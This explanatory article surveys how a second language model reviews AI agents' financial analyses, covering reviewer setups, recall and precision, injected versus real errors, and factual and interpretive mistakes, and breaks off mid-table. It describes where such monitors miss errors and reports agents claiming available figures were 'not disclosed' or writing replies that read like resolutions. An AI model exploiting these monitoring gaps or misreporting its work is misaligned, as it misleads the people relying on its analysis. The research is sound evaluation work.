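# Error detection by a second language model reviewing agent-produced analysis

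## How one language model reviews another's analysis

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search, databases and code. Agents now read company filings, query business data and write up what they find. Their write-ups contain mistakes, so many organisations have a second language model check the work for errors before anyone relies on it. Research papers call this second model a judge, a critic or a verifier, but a plainer name is "reviewing model".

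*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that such a review ought to catch. An agent describing when Apple's lease obligations fall due correctly put the share due after more than five years at 43.3%, but called this the majority. From this it inferred that the schedule "minimizes near-term liquidity pressure", meaning that the leases will put little strain on Apple's cash in the next few years. In fact, most of the obligations fall due within five years, so the inference rests on a false premise. A program that recomputed the percentage from the lease table would miss this error.

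Reviewing models have to deal with both interpretive and factual mistakes. An agent makes an interpretive mistake when it draws a conclusion that its correct figures do not support, or when it chooses the wrong method or definition. A factual mistake is a claim that the source contradicts or does not support, such as a revenue figure from the wrong year.

### The parts of a review

A review starts from the agent's trajectory, the full record of its run. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, writes a trajectory as

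τ = (g, s₁, …, s_T, a), where each step is s_t = (h_t, c_t, o_t).

Here g is the task and a is the final answer. Each step holds the agent's reasoning h, its tool call c, and the tool's result o. The notation also fits the Apple case, although Ghafouri's agents worked with hospital records. In the Apple case, g is the question about leases, a tool call is a query to a table from Apple's annual report, and a is the paragraph with the 43.3% figure. The question comes from Snorkel AI's *Finance Reasoning*, a benchmark of 79 questions written with financial experts. The questions take an average of 12 steps of reasoning and tool use to answer.

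The final answer usually contains several claims that a reader could check separately. The Apple answer has at least three: that 43.3% of the obligations fall due after five years, that this is the majority, and that near-term pressure is therefore low. The first claim is correct. The second is wrong because 43.3% is less than half. The third is a judgement, and to test it a reviewer would want to compare the amounts due in the next year or two with Apple's cash. Guan and colleagues represent a numerical claim by its value, the calculation that produced it and the sources the agent cites. That form suits the first claim much better than the third, which has no value to recompute.

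The evidence and instructions that a reviewing model receives have a large effect on what it can find. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the simplest kind of review as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), in which the reviewing model J takes the work under review x and the supplied context C and returns a verdict ŷ. Apart from what it learned in training, the reviewer has only x and C to work with. The survey contrasts this with reviewers that are themselves agents. Such a reviewer picks a check, carries it out (by opening a filing or rerunning a query, say), adds the result to what it already has, and repeats this until it reaches a verdict.

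The instructions can be short. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reviewers of agents, includes the full prompt for judging agents that operate graphical interfaces. The reviewing model receives the task and the trajectory, along with instructions to be neutral and to look for errors, inconsistencies and failures. It must explain its reasoning before giving a verdict of true or false in a fixed, machine-readable format.

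A reviewing model gives at least a true-or-false verdict on the agent's analysis. Guan and colleagues let the model accept or reject the analysis, or abstain when the evidence is too thin to do either. Ghafouri's reviewing models return a confidence along with the verdict, as well as the step they identify as the agent's mistake and the type of error. The reviewing model in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) attaches each comment to a quoted passage of the work under review.

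A flag can be right by accident, so its location and reasoning both matter. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced data scientists to grade flags that models had raised on customer-support and coding agents. The graders marked each flag as spot on, as right about the place but poorly reasoned, or as one the model should not have raised. They agreed with the strongest model about the location of an error about 88% of the time and about the reasoning about 65% of the time. So in nearly a quarter of its flags, the model located a real error but explained it badly. A good review of the Apple answer would reject it by pointing to the word "majority" and noting that 43.3% is less than half. A review that rejected it because 43.3% was miscalculated would look the same in most statistics, but it would lead an analyst to recheck a correct number.

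### Self-checking and answer keys

A similar practice is to have the agent recheck its own work. This takes few resources, but McAleese and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, note that self-correction has succeeded more clearly when the model receives additional information while correcting than when it only rereads what it wrote. Guan and colleagues object that self-critique relies on the model being tested. Using a second model reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because both models can miss the same errors.

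In the second, a model grades an answer against a known correct one. Snorkel AI marks agents' answers this way, giving Claude Sonnet 3.7 the correct answer. An early experiment suggests that this is easier than grading without one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, each in two orders. GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with a plain prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. It could solve one elementary problem when asked separately, but when judging, it followed the wrong answer it was shown. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the exact numbers will not carry over. But an analyst with a new question about Apple has no reference solution, so a grader's accuracy with one is weak evidence of how well a reviewer will do without it.

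### Measuring a reviewer

Guan and colleagues gave 357 answers from Snorkel AI's dataset to an ordinary reviewing model, Claude Haiku 4.5 with a simple prompt. It read each question and the agent's whole trajectory, without the correct answer. These are the counts:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 155 | 12 | 0 | 167 |
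| Wrong answers | 120 | 69 | 1 | 190 |
| Total | 275 | 81 | 1 | 357 |

Four measures follow from the table, if a rejection counts as a flag:

- Recall is the share of actual errors that the reviewer flags: 69 of 190, or 36%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags as wrong: 12 of 167, or 7%. Many papers call it the false positive rate.
- Precision of flags is the share of flagged items that are in fact wrong: 69 of 81, or 85%.
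- Accepted-claim precision is the share of accepted answers that are in fact correct: 155 of 275, or 56%.

An analyst who has to follow up each flag cares most about the precision of flags. Someone who plans to use whatever the reviewer accepts needs high accepted-claim precision, and here it is poor. Without any review, 47% of the answers were correct, and the share was only about ten percentage points higher among the answers the reviewer accepted. A reviewer can also raise this measure by abstaining on difficult cases, so Guan and colleagues also report coverage, the share of answers on which the reviewer reached a decision (99.7% in this test).

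Recall and false alarms tend to rise together. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that longer critiques also contained more invented bugs and quibbles.

Both kinds of precision depend on the share of answers that are wrong, which was more than half in this dataset. If the same reviewer, with the same recall and false alarm rate, read 1,000 answers of which only 50 were wrong, it would flag about 18 of the wrong answers and 68 of the correct ones. The precision of its flags would fall from 85% to 21%, while accepted-claim precision would rise to about 97%. Ghafouri reports the same effect for the strongest of six reviewing models. If 1% of trajectories contained a fault, only 25% of that model's warnings would point to a real one, compared with 63% if 5% did.

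### Injected errors and real ones

To fill in such a table, researchers must know which items are wrong. One way is to put a known mistake (an injected error) into correct work and see whether the reviewer finds it. Ghafouri started from 193 correct trajectories and made 416 copies, each with a single fault, such as a medication dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. The reviewing models judged originals and copies separately. They also judged 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to test whether editing alone would trigger a flag.

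The originals are essential to this design. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and injected four types of fault that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A reviewing model that saw only the customer's request and that reply had no way of detecting them. It nevertheless flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, because it flagged the matching originals just as often. Mohammadi and Ghafouri therefore both report paired discrimination:

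Δ = (share of faulty copies that the reviewer flags) − (share of their originals that it flags).

Δ was zero for those four types. A smaller model in the same study flagged 397 of 400 trajectories, so it had a recall of 99% but could not tell good work from bad. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for scientific papers, including one clean copy of each alongside three with injected errors.

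Testing a reviewer on injected errors can hide the difference between a researcher's errors and an agent's. Mohammadi's better reviewer flagged 44 of 50 injected cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a model drove the agent, 13 of 60 runs went wrong, all by stopping early, and the same reviewing setup flagged 6 of them. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution, which the injection program never produced. Thirteen runs is a very small sample, but Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) also saw a drop in *Beyond Imitation*. Their system for reviewing research papers caught more than 70% of the contradictions they had inserted into papers' main claims. For papers withdrawn because of real errors, it raised a concern similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in only 26% of cases. Part of that gap may come from the subject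 matter, since the withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics and the others were about machine learning. The inserted contradictions may also have been easier to spot, since human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences.

Injected errors are not always easier to find than errors a model makes itself. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to check that a reviewing model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than ChatGPT's own bugs that human raters had already caught.

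The other way is to collect errors that agents really made. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts read the trajectories of web-browsing agents and answered set questions about each, chiefly whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers then compared the reviewing models' answers with the experts'. This method keeps the natural mix of errors, but people must first find them. An error that nobody noticed is counted as correct work, and a reviewing model that does notice it is marked as raising a false alarm. Pisupati and colleagues had their graders read only trajectories in which a model had flagged something, which took 20 to 30 minutes each. As they acknowledge, this design favours precision over recall, because an error that no model flagged may never reach a grader.

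The counts in the table above depend on Snorkel AI's grading, which uses a model that is given the known answer, so the 36% is recall measured against another model's marking. The grading also labels each answer as a whole, so a reviewer that rejected the Apple answer for a bad reason would score as well as one that noticed the missing majority.

### From model judges to reviewers of agents

Zheng and colleagues published the first systematic study of "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023. They found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, although choosing the better answer is a different task from finding an error in one. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used human ratings of critiques to train a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred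 model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but the models also reported far more bugs that did not exist. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, describes later work that introduced the term "Agent-as-a-Judge", in which a reviewing agent inspected the intermediate steps of coding agents on 55 software-development tasks. In one comparison, it disagreed with the majority view of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a single model judge. A reviewer can often settle a doubt about code by running the program, but can't test a claim such as "Apple's leases put little pressure on its cash" that way.

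## Factual mistakes in agents' analyses

Agents mostly get facts wrong by using the wrong data, and only rarely by miscalculating. Guan and colleagues had a language model sort the 190 wrong answers from Snorkel AI's dataset by the earliest cause of each:

| Kind of mistake | What it covers | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Evidence that is missing, wrong or does not support the claim | 145 | 76.3% |
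| Method or interpretation | A wrong definition, method, formula or reading of the result | 32 | 16.8% |
| Comparability | Figures that do not match in company, unit, metric or accounting basis | 8 | 4.2% |
| Period | A period that is wrong, out of date or not yet available | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic | A slip in calculation or sign, or a broken accounting identity | 2 | 1.1% |

An accounting identity is a relation that must hold between reported figures, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. The next section covers the 32 mistakes of method and interpretation.

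One agent, asked to report how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed, queried a table of total income before tax when it needed income from continuing operations. It reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Such a mistake is hard to notice because a query to the wrong table still returns a number. Slips in arithmetic are easier to spot. Another agent, working out how lower interest rates would affect Citibank's pension expense, correctly computed −27 + 21 = −6 and then reported a $6 million increase.

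These percentages are rough. A single call to Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned each label, using the agent's tool calls and the dataset's explanation of why the answer was wrong, and no human validated the results. Each answer has only one label, so if an agent reads the wrong table and then draws a bad conclusion from it, the answer counts only as a source mistake. Some cases fit two rows of the table. For example, one agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024, which is a mistake of both period and comparability. The answers also came from models released in 2025, which Snorkel AI's *Agent Finance Reasoning* (2025) lists as o3, o4-mini, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

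Newer models show a similar pattern. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinDeepIndicator*, asked agents to find data on the web and calculate financial indicators, such as IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets between 2019 and 2021. They then recorded the first error in each of 300 failures, 100 from each of three agents. The first error was in the data in 87.7% of cases: wrong data in 50.1%, missing fields in 19.8%, the wrong time window in 10.2% and a wrong unit conversion in 7.6%. It was in the formula in 8.6% of cases and in the calculation in 2.7%.

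Yang and colleagues also tested this more directly by giving the agents the formula and the raw data. Accuracy then generally passed 80%, and often came close to 100%, on indicators built from company accounts or national statistics. When the agents had to find everything themselves, the best got about 40% of all final answers right. This comparison is better evidence than the labels because it does not depend on anyone's judgement about what caused an error. The one exception was indicators computed from price histories, such as volatility, which stayed difficult even with the data supplied because they involve long chains of calculation over moving time windows.

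Guan and colleagues' source category includes both invented figures and real figures taken from the wrong table. Invention seems to be the smaller problem of the two. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) covers 20,682 failures by twenty models. Missing or partial information accounts for 48.9% of them, misunderstanding for 44.7% and fabrication for 9.1%, with some overlap. The rate of fabrication ranged from 0.08% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.0% for Mistral 3, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent.

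The share of period mistakes depends heavily on the task. It was 1.6% in Guan and colleagues' sample and 10.2% in Yang and colleagues'. Some tasks require an agent to use only what an investor could have known on a past date. On such tasks, *BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found timing violations in 193 of 380 runs whose results matched the reference.

The cause assigned to a mistake also depends on the classification scheme. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes an agent that opened a company's annual report for fiscal 2024 although the report for fiscal 2025 was in the same search result. The study attributed this mistake to the agent's instructions because the remedy was an instruction to check the period, though most people would call it a data problem. Under this scheme, none of the failures had data as their main cause. The study also ran each question three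 times, and the agent's mistakes could differ between runs. On a question about VSE Corporation, the agent rounded 60.41 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 60 in one run, and in another divided by the revenue of one segment instead of the whole company. A reviewer that has learned how an agent failed on a question before may therefore look for the wrong mistake.

### Right numbers attached to the wrong thing

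A figure copied exactly from a company's filing can still be the wrong answer. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error with 540 questions and 2,163 documents from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database. Of the questions, 220 concern Form 13F, the quarterly report of large investment managers' shareholdings; 200 concern deferred pay that companies owe their executives; and 120 concern ordinary financial statements.

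Three agents answered all the questions: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each worked through the same four stages. It searched the documents, copied out the lines it needed, calculated, and wrote a short report with citations. A program then extracted the numerical claims from the report and gave each one three separate verdicts:

- Value: the digits match the cited source, and any arithmetic is correct.
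- Binding: the number refers to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the claim states. Scope means, for example, whether a holding belongs to one manager or to a whole group.
- Support: the cited source is authoritative and current, and backs both the number and its meaning.

One question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive, a video game company, the Point72 group of investment managers held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, but the group held 2,854,645 shares across three filers. The claim passes on value because one member of the group reported 256 shares on its own form. It fails on binding because it has the wrong entity and scope, and on support because the cited row doesn't give the group's total. The agent's records show that the error occurred at the second stage, when the agent copied out the line. Later stages processed the number correctly.

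Two common checks would not explain this error. A program that searches the filing for "256" would find the number and accept the claim. Comparing the answer with a reference answer would show that it is wrong, but not whether the agent miscopied, miscalculated or read the wrong row.

Zhu and colleagues call such a mistake "right number, wrong account". For N claims, its rate is

r = (1/N) Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ),

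where Vᵢ is 1 if claim i passes on value and 0 if it fails, and Bᵢ is the same for binding. Each term equals 1 only when the number is right and its meaning is wrong. The separate pass rates for value and binding are not enough to work this out. In two sets of 100 claims, both checks might have a pass rate of 90%. If the same ten claims fail both checks, r is zero, and if ten different claims fail each check, r is 10%.

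These are the results for the claims that the program could score:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Pass on value | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Pass on binding | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Pass on support | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Right number, wrong account | 90 (6.2%) | 71 (5.3%) | 233 (14.9%) |
| Claims failing any check | 110 | 92 | 345 |
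| Right number, wrong account, as a share of failing claims | 81.8% | 77.2% | 67.5% |

Most of the claims were correct. Among those that failed, between 67.5% and 81.8%, depending on the agent, had the right number attached to the wrong thing (a binding failure). The design of the test accounts for some of this. The value check ignores scale, so an agent that reads dollars as thousands of dollars fails on binding. Correct arithmetic that gives the wrong result also counts as a binding failure, on the grounds that the agent chose the wrong inputs or operation. Without these arithmetic cases, the share falls to between 54% and 72%.

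In 64% of these claims, the agent used the wrong concept. When asked for ExxonMobil's debt due within a year, Claude gave $4,892 million, which covered only the long-term debt falling due. The full figure was $4,955 million, including $63 million of bank loans. Period errors made up 13%. DeepSeek, for instance, took a Microsoft debt figure from a first-quarter report and gave it as the fiscal year-end figure. Errors of entity or scope, like the Point72 answer, made up 12%. The Walmart answer also looks like a concept error, because the figure appears in a real table but is for a different measure of income.

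More capable models do not necessarily avoid these mistakes. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, seven agents were asked about the cash-flow movement in a company's share capital, 26.4 million, but reported the balance, 933.6 million. Misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the failed attempts by the most capable agents, compared with 52% for the others. The most capable agents made far fewer errors in building the spreadsheets, but no fewer misreadings.

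Agents had the most trouble with group holdings in Zhu and colleagues' test. On questions about a group's total, only 41.9% to 48.5% of claims passed on binding, depending on the agent, compared with 87.8% to 100% on questions about one manager's position. About 91% of claims on the group questions still passed on value. The group questions made up 11% of the test but produced 172 of the 394 wrong-account claims. In 86 of those, the agent gave one filer's holding as the group's. The questions cover only nine groups, so the rates could be quite different in a larger sample.

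Some of the errors probably come from the search rather than careless reading. Each agent could make up to six searches, each returning five passages. In a separate trial with standard queries, that many searches found all the necessary passages for 57% of the questions, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest holdings. An agent that never sees the other members' filings cannot add up the group's shares, though it could say that the filings are missing. Claude and GPT-6 Astra declined to answer about 17% to 18% of the items in the questions, while DeepSeek declined 3.3%.

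A wrong-account claim can still give the correct answer, as happened in 37 of the 394 cases. In one, the agent had to find Apple's limit on deferred pay in the company's fiscal 2022 proxy statement (the yearly document that discloses executives' pay). It took the limit, 50%, from the fiscal 2024 statement instead. The limit was the same in both years, so a reviewer with an answer key would pass the claim. The same mistake would give a wrong answer for any company that had changed its limit.

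A program produced all these verdicts, and 172 of the 224 failures that Zhu and colleagues sampled from an early version were the program's mistakes. Fixing the program raised Claude's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change in Claude's answers. A financial analyst then checked 360 claims against the filings. The analyst's verdicts suggest that about 20% of the final program's binding failures were correct claims, and that about 5% of its passes were wrong. These errors partly cancel out, so the overall pass rate is 88.0% by the analyst's verdicts and 90.6% by the program's. Of 152 sampled claims with a failure, 131 had the right number attached to the wrong thing, so the main finding does not depend on the program alone.

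### Errors in whole reports

People usually read an analysis as a whole, and one wrong figure can mislead them even if the rest is correct. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this could happen. Four systems wrote 1,440 investment memos covering 30 companies over 12 quarters. Each memo drew only on official documents, such as the quarterly or annual filing and the earnings release. Two of the systems were agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash, wrote each memo in a single call with the documents in the prompt.

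Luo and colleagues split the memos into 77,272 claims and used an automated verifier to check each claim against the documents. The verifier labelled a claim "refuted" only if evidence about the same company, period, metric and accounting basis contradicted it. Between 1.17% and 1.77% of claims were refuted, but between 36.94% and 41.11% of memos contained at least one refuted claim.

A memo makes about 50 or 60 claims, so even a low error rate adds up. Suppose that each claim has the same probability p of being refuted and that errors are independent. A single claim is then free of error with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in a memo are free of error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one error is therefore

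1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Codex, p is 0.0177 and n averages 63.2. This gives 1 − 0.9823^63.2, or about 68%. The same calculation for all four systems, set beside what Luo and colleagues observed, gives:

| System | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with an error, by the formula | Memos with an error, observed | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.94% | 3.02 |
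| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.56% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.28% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.11% | 1.54 |

Luo and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration because they expected errors to cluster. Errors did cluster, most strongly in Codex's memos. If Codex's errors were independent, its memos with at least one error would average about 1.7 errors, but they averaged 3.02. Codex wrote 25 memos with six or more refuted claims, and no other system wrote more than one. With its errors concentrated in fewer memos, Codex produced the most memos without a refuted claim despite having the highest error rate per claim. One confirmed error in a Codex memo is therefore a good reason for a reviewer to check the rest closely.

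By the same formula, a memo of 50 claims has less than a 5% chance of containing an error only if p is about 0.1% or lower, which is less than a tenth of the rate for any of these systems.

Part of the clustering comes from claims that a figure was "not disclosed" when the documents contained it. Codex made 132 of these among its 402 refuted claims, Qwen made two, and Claude and DeepSeek made none. All four agents had the same instruction to say that a figure was not disclosed if it was unavailable, so the instruction alone cannot explain the difference.

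Codex's memo on Home Depot's fourth quarter of fiscal 2024 contains several of these claims. In three sections, it lists growth in comparable sales, a standard retail measure that excludes effects such as an extra week in the quarter, as not disclosed. The company's release, as it appears in Georgia CEO's *Home Depot Announces Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* (2025), reports growth of 0.8%. The omission matters because the memo reports that total sales rose by 14.1%, or $4.9 billion, and readers need the comparable figure to put that growth in perspective. The quarter had 14 weeks instead of 13, and the extra week supplied about $2.5 billion of the increase.

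*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) also describes agents that gave up on a search too early. They read only the most obvious document and concluded that the details were unavailable. One looked at a shipping cutoff schedule but not the full shipping log, which had the information it needed. Agents in the study also made the opposite mistake of carrying out a check with whatever data they had when the necessary information was missing.

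When an agent claims that the documents don't contain something, there is no passage to cite, so the reviewer has to search all the documents itself. It also can't assume such claims are false, because some are true. For example, companies may leave a column out of the table of executives' deferred pay if they have nothing to report in it, and Zhu and colleagues' reference answers for those cases are "not reported".

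Most of the remaining refuted claims gave a wrong value. These made up 61% of refuted claims for Codex and 75% to 88% for the other systems. Wrong growth calculations made up 6% to 25%, far more than the 1.1% for arithmetic mistakes in Guan and colleagues' classification. Some of these may be correct calculations from a wrong starting figure, which Guan and colleagues would have counted as source mistakes.

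All these figures depend on the verifier's labels. Human reviewers checked 200 of the refuted claims and confirmed 188, or 94%. The verifier refuted 7 of the 47 claims in the Home Depot memo, but two of the seven give sales per retail square foot as $556.90, which is almost certainly correct. IBKR Campus, an education site run by the broker Interactive Brokers, gives $550.50 for the same quarter a year earlier, and the stock research firm Zacks reports that the measure then rose by 1.2%, which comes to about $557. The verifier labelled the same figure "partially verified" where it appeared in the memo's table. Luo and colleagues report that the verifier sometimes compared a quarterly figure with evidence for the full year, which may have happened here.

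Errors that the verifier missed are a bigger unknown. It left 5% to 11% of claims unresolved, depending on the system, and Luo and colleagues do not count these as errors. They note that claims about events after the reporting period are often unresolved because no sentence in the documents contradicts them. They also audited a sample of the claims labelled "verified", but their paper has blank placeholders where the results should be. The verifier gave that label to 33,878 claims and refuted 1,063. If 3% of the verified claims were wrong, the number of errors in the memos would roughly double.

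## Interpretive mistakes in agents' analyses

An analysis can mislead readers even when the agent has found the right figures and copied them correctly. The agent may use the wrong definition, misread the direction of a result, conclude more than the data support, or rely on information that wasn't available at the time. Guan and colleagues counted 32 such mistakes, which is probably an undercount because their scheme groups misread signs with arithmetic mistakes and the use of later information with period mistakes.

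### Wrong definitions and denominators

One agent had to assess how significant the Resource Industries segment is to Caterpillar. It divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. According to Guan and colleagues, it should have divided by the combined revenue of all reportable segments (the parts of a business that a company must report on separately), which gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both totals, so a better search would not have prevented the mistake.

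The combined segment revenue must be about 9% larger than the company's revenue, since 19.1 / 17.5 ≈ 1.09. Segments sell to one another, and a company leaves those internal sales out of its overall total, so the segment revenues can add up to more than the company's revenue. Both percentages are therefore calculated correctly but use different totals, and a program that repeats the agent's division will get 19.1% again.

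To catch this mistake, a reviewer has to work out which quantity the question asks for before looking at the agent's formula. Guan and colleagues' checking system uses the definition in the question if there is one, and otherwise uses its list of standard definitions. For example, if a question defines a ratio as 2019 revenue divided by the average value of property, plant and equipment in 2018 and 2019, the system checks for that average and ignores the usual formula. If neither the question nor the list supplies a definition, the system skips the check, and someone has to decide which definition a competent analyst would use.

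An agent can also misinterpret data by averaging it the wrong way. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, tested two agents that analyse supply-chain forecasts at Amazon. One test question asks how accurate the forecasts for a product category were, and the marking notes warn against averaging the rows of the data. Suppose a category has two products. One sells 1,000 units and the forecast misses by 100. The other sells 10 units and the forecast misses by 10. The average of the two error rates, 10% and 100%, is 55%, but the forecasts missed by only 110 units out of 1,010, or about 11%.

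### Misread signs and directions

In the Citibank case, the agent correctly calculated a change of −6 in pension expense but then described it as an increase of $6 million.

A reviewer can catch a sign error by turning the agent's sentence back into a number. If the agent calculated −6 but wrote "an increase of $6 million," the sentence means +6 and doesn't match the calculation. The reviewer also needs to know what a minus sign means in that table, since −6 is good for an expense and bad for a profit.

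This is harder with an unfamiliar measure, as a case from the Amazon study shows. One of the two agents analyses forecasts of when purchase orders will reach warehouses. A forecast is well calibrated if events match its stated probabilities, so if it predicts that 90% of orders will arrive within 20 days, about 90% of them should. The agent calculated the calibration figures but misread the direction of the main coefficient. It reported that the forecasts were "well-calibrated" when its own figures showed systematic underbias, meaning the forecasts were consistently too low. Someone planning warehouse work from that report would keep expecting orders too early.

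The human reviewer did not know how to interpret this metric and accepted the agent's description. A reviewing model then compared the calculated values with the agent's interpretation and flagged four cases where they were inconsistent. The researchers rechecked these cases and changed all four labels from "pass" to "fail". The study's final count was five accuracy failures for this agent, compared with one under the original human labels.

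Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues attribute the model's success to its access to the full record of the agent's run and to marking criteria specific to the subject. Without those criteria, a reviewing model might have accepted the agent's description too. All four cases involve the same kind of misreading, so they are weaker evidence than catching four unrelated errors would be. Any misreading that both the person and the model accepted would not have been counted.

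### Conclusions stronger than the data

One comparison could disprove the agent's claim that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations was "the majority". Other overstated conclusions cannot be detected from the agent's figures. In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026) had agents develop formulas that score stocks each day to predict their returns. The agents could see results only for 2022 and 2023, and the researchers then tested the formulas on 2024 and 2025. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility, and treated a ratio of 2 or more as usable.

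On one task, muse-spark-1.3 produced a formula with a ratio of 3.27 in the first period and 0.29 in the second. The 3.27 was accurate, but it was poor evidence that the formula could predict returns, because the model had proposed between 101 and 270 ideas on each task, and with that many attempts some will do well by chance. The first-period results also did not indicate how the formulas would perform later. The four models' selected formulas had nearly identical average ratios in the first period, between 3.68 and 3.86, while their combined formulas averaged between 2.30 and 4.48 in the second.

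To judge such a claim, a reviewer needs more than the final formula and its record. It also needs to know how many alternatives the agent tried and whether the agent held back any data to test the formula it chose.

Human authors overstate their results too. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had agents recheck ten studies from a management journal using the studies' own data. Five of the ten contained an explicit assurance that the data did not support. One stated that its results were similar without some of the groups affected by a policy. When the agents left those groups out, the estimated effect fell to almost zero.

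A reviewer can check each conclusion by working out what figures would make it true, then looking up or calculating the actual figures. "Majority" requires more than 50%, and "similar without these groups" requires an estimate close to the original. *The Monday Morning Agent* (Ismay and Smith, 2026) describes a second agent that checks the wording, limits of scope and numbers in an analysis of a common claim about football. It can find wording that misrepresents a finding although every count in the analysis is accurate.

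### Information from after the decision date

Look-ahead is the use of information that was not yet available when the decision under study was made. It differs from using a figure for the wrong period, because the figure may belong to the right period. A company's results for the year to December usually come out the following February, so an analysis of what an investor should have done in mid-January cannot use them. A correct result can hide this problem, as it did in about half of the matching runs that Bo and colleagues checked.

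In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, the agents' formulas ran at the opening of each trading day and were allowed to use only data available by then. On one task, muse-spark-1.3 applied a filter meant for the previous day's data to the same day's data. All 210 of its candidate formulas therefore used that day's closing price before the market had closed. The scoring program removed the ten formulas it would otherwise have selected, and the run scored zero.

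Zhang, Yang and Meng's categories of failure include look-ahead, misreading the source report, using a data field with the wrong definition, getting a direction or scale wrong, and losing track of the goal or records during a long session. In 28 runs, they found no misread reports or misused fields, and they found look-ahead in only one run. A single language model assigned these labels, and no human had reviewed them.

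A reviewer can check that each document came out on or before the decision date, but checking code takes more work. The researchers' program first flagged 627 of 3,897 candidate formulas because they seemed to read same-day data. It then traced each value back through the code and cleared 417 of them because they always used the previous day's value. A reviewer that objected to every apparent use of same-day data would have been wrong in about two-thirds of those cases.

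### Errors and defensible choices

A value of −6 is not an increase under any reasonable definition. The Caterpillar answer is less clearly wrong. If the question is only how significant a segment is, many analysts would divide by the company's revenue, as the agent did. The answer is an error only if the question or standard practice requires the other denominator.

The choice of measure can sometimes reverse a result. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and asked how six features of the market had changed. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because SPY's share price rose over the period. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the volume estimates. The middle half of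 all the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points, but among agents that made the same choice it spanned at most 0.25 points.

Human researchers disagree in similar ways, so their results offer a yardstick. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, repeated an experiment in which 164 research teams had analysed trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large eurozone companies. The teams had estimated the yearly change in six quantities. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the same instructions 158 times. The model wrote code from a description of the data, and the researchers ran it on their own computers because the data were confidential. These are the results, in per cent a year, with the spread of the middle half of the estimates in percentage points:

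| Quantity | AI median | Human median | AI spread | Human spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Realized bid-ask spread (a trading cost) | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Clients' realized bid-ask spread | −0.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Share of client trades made by market order | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
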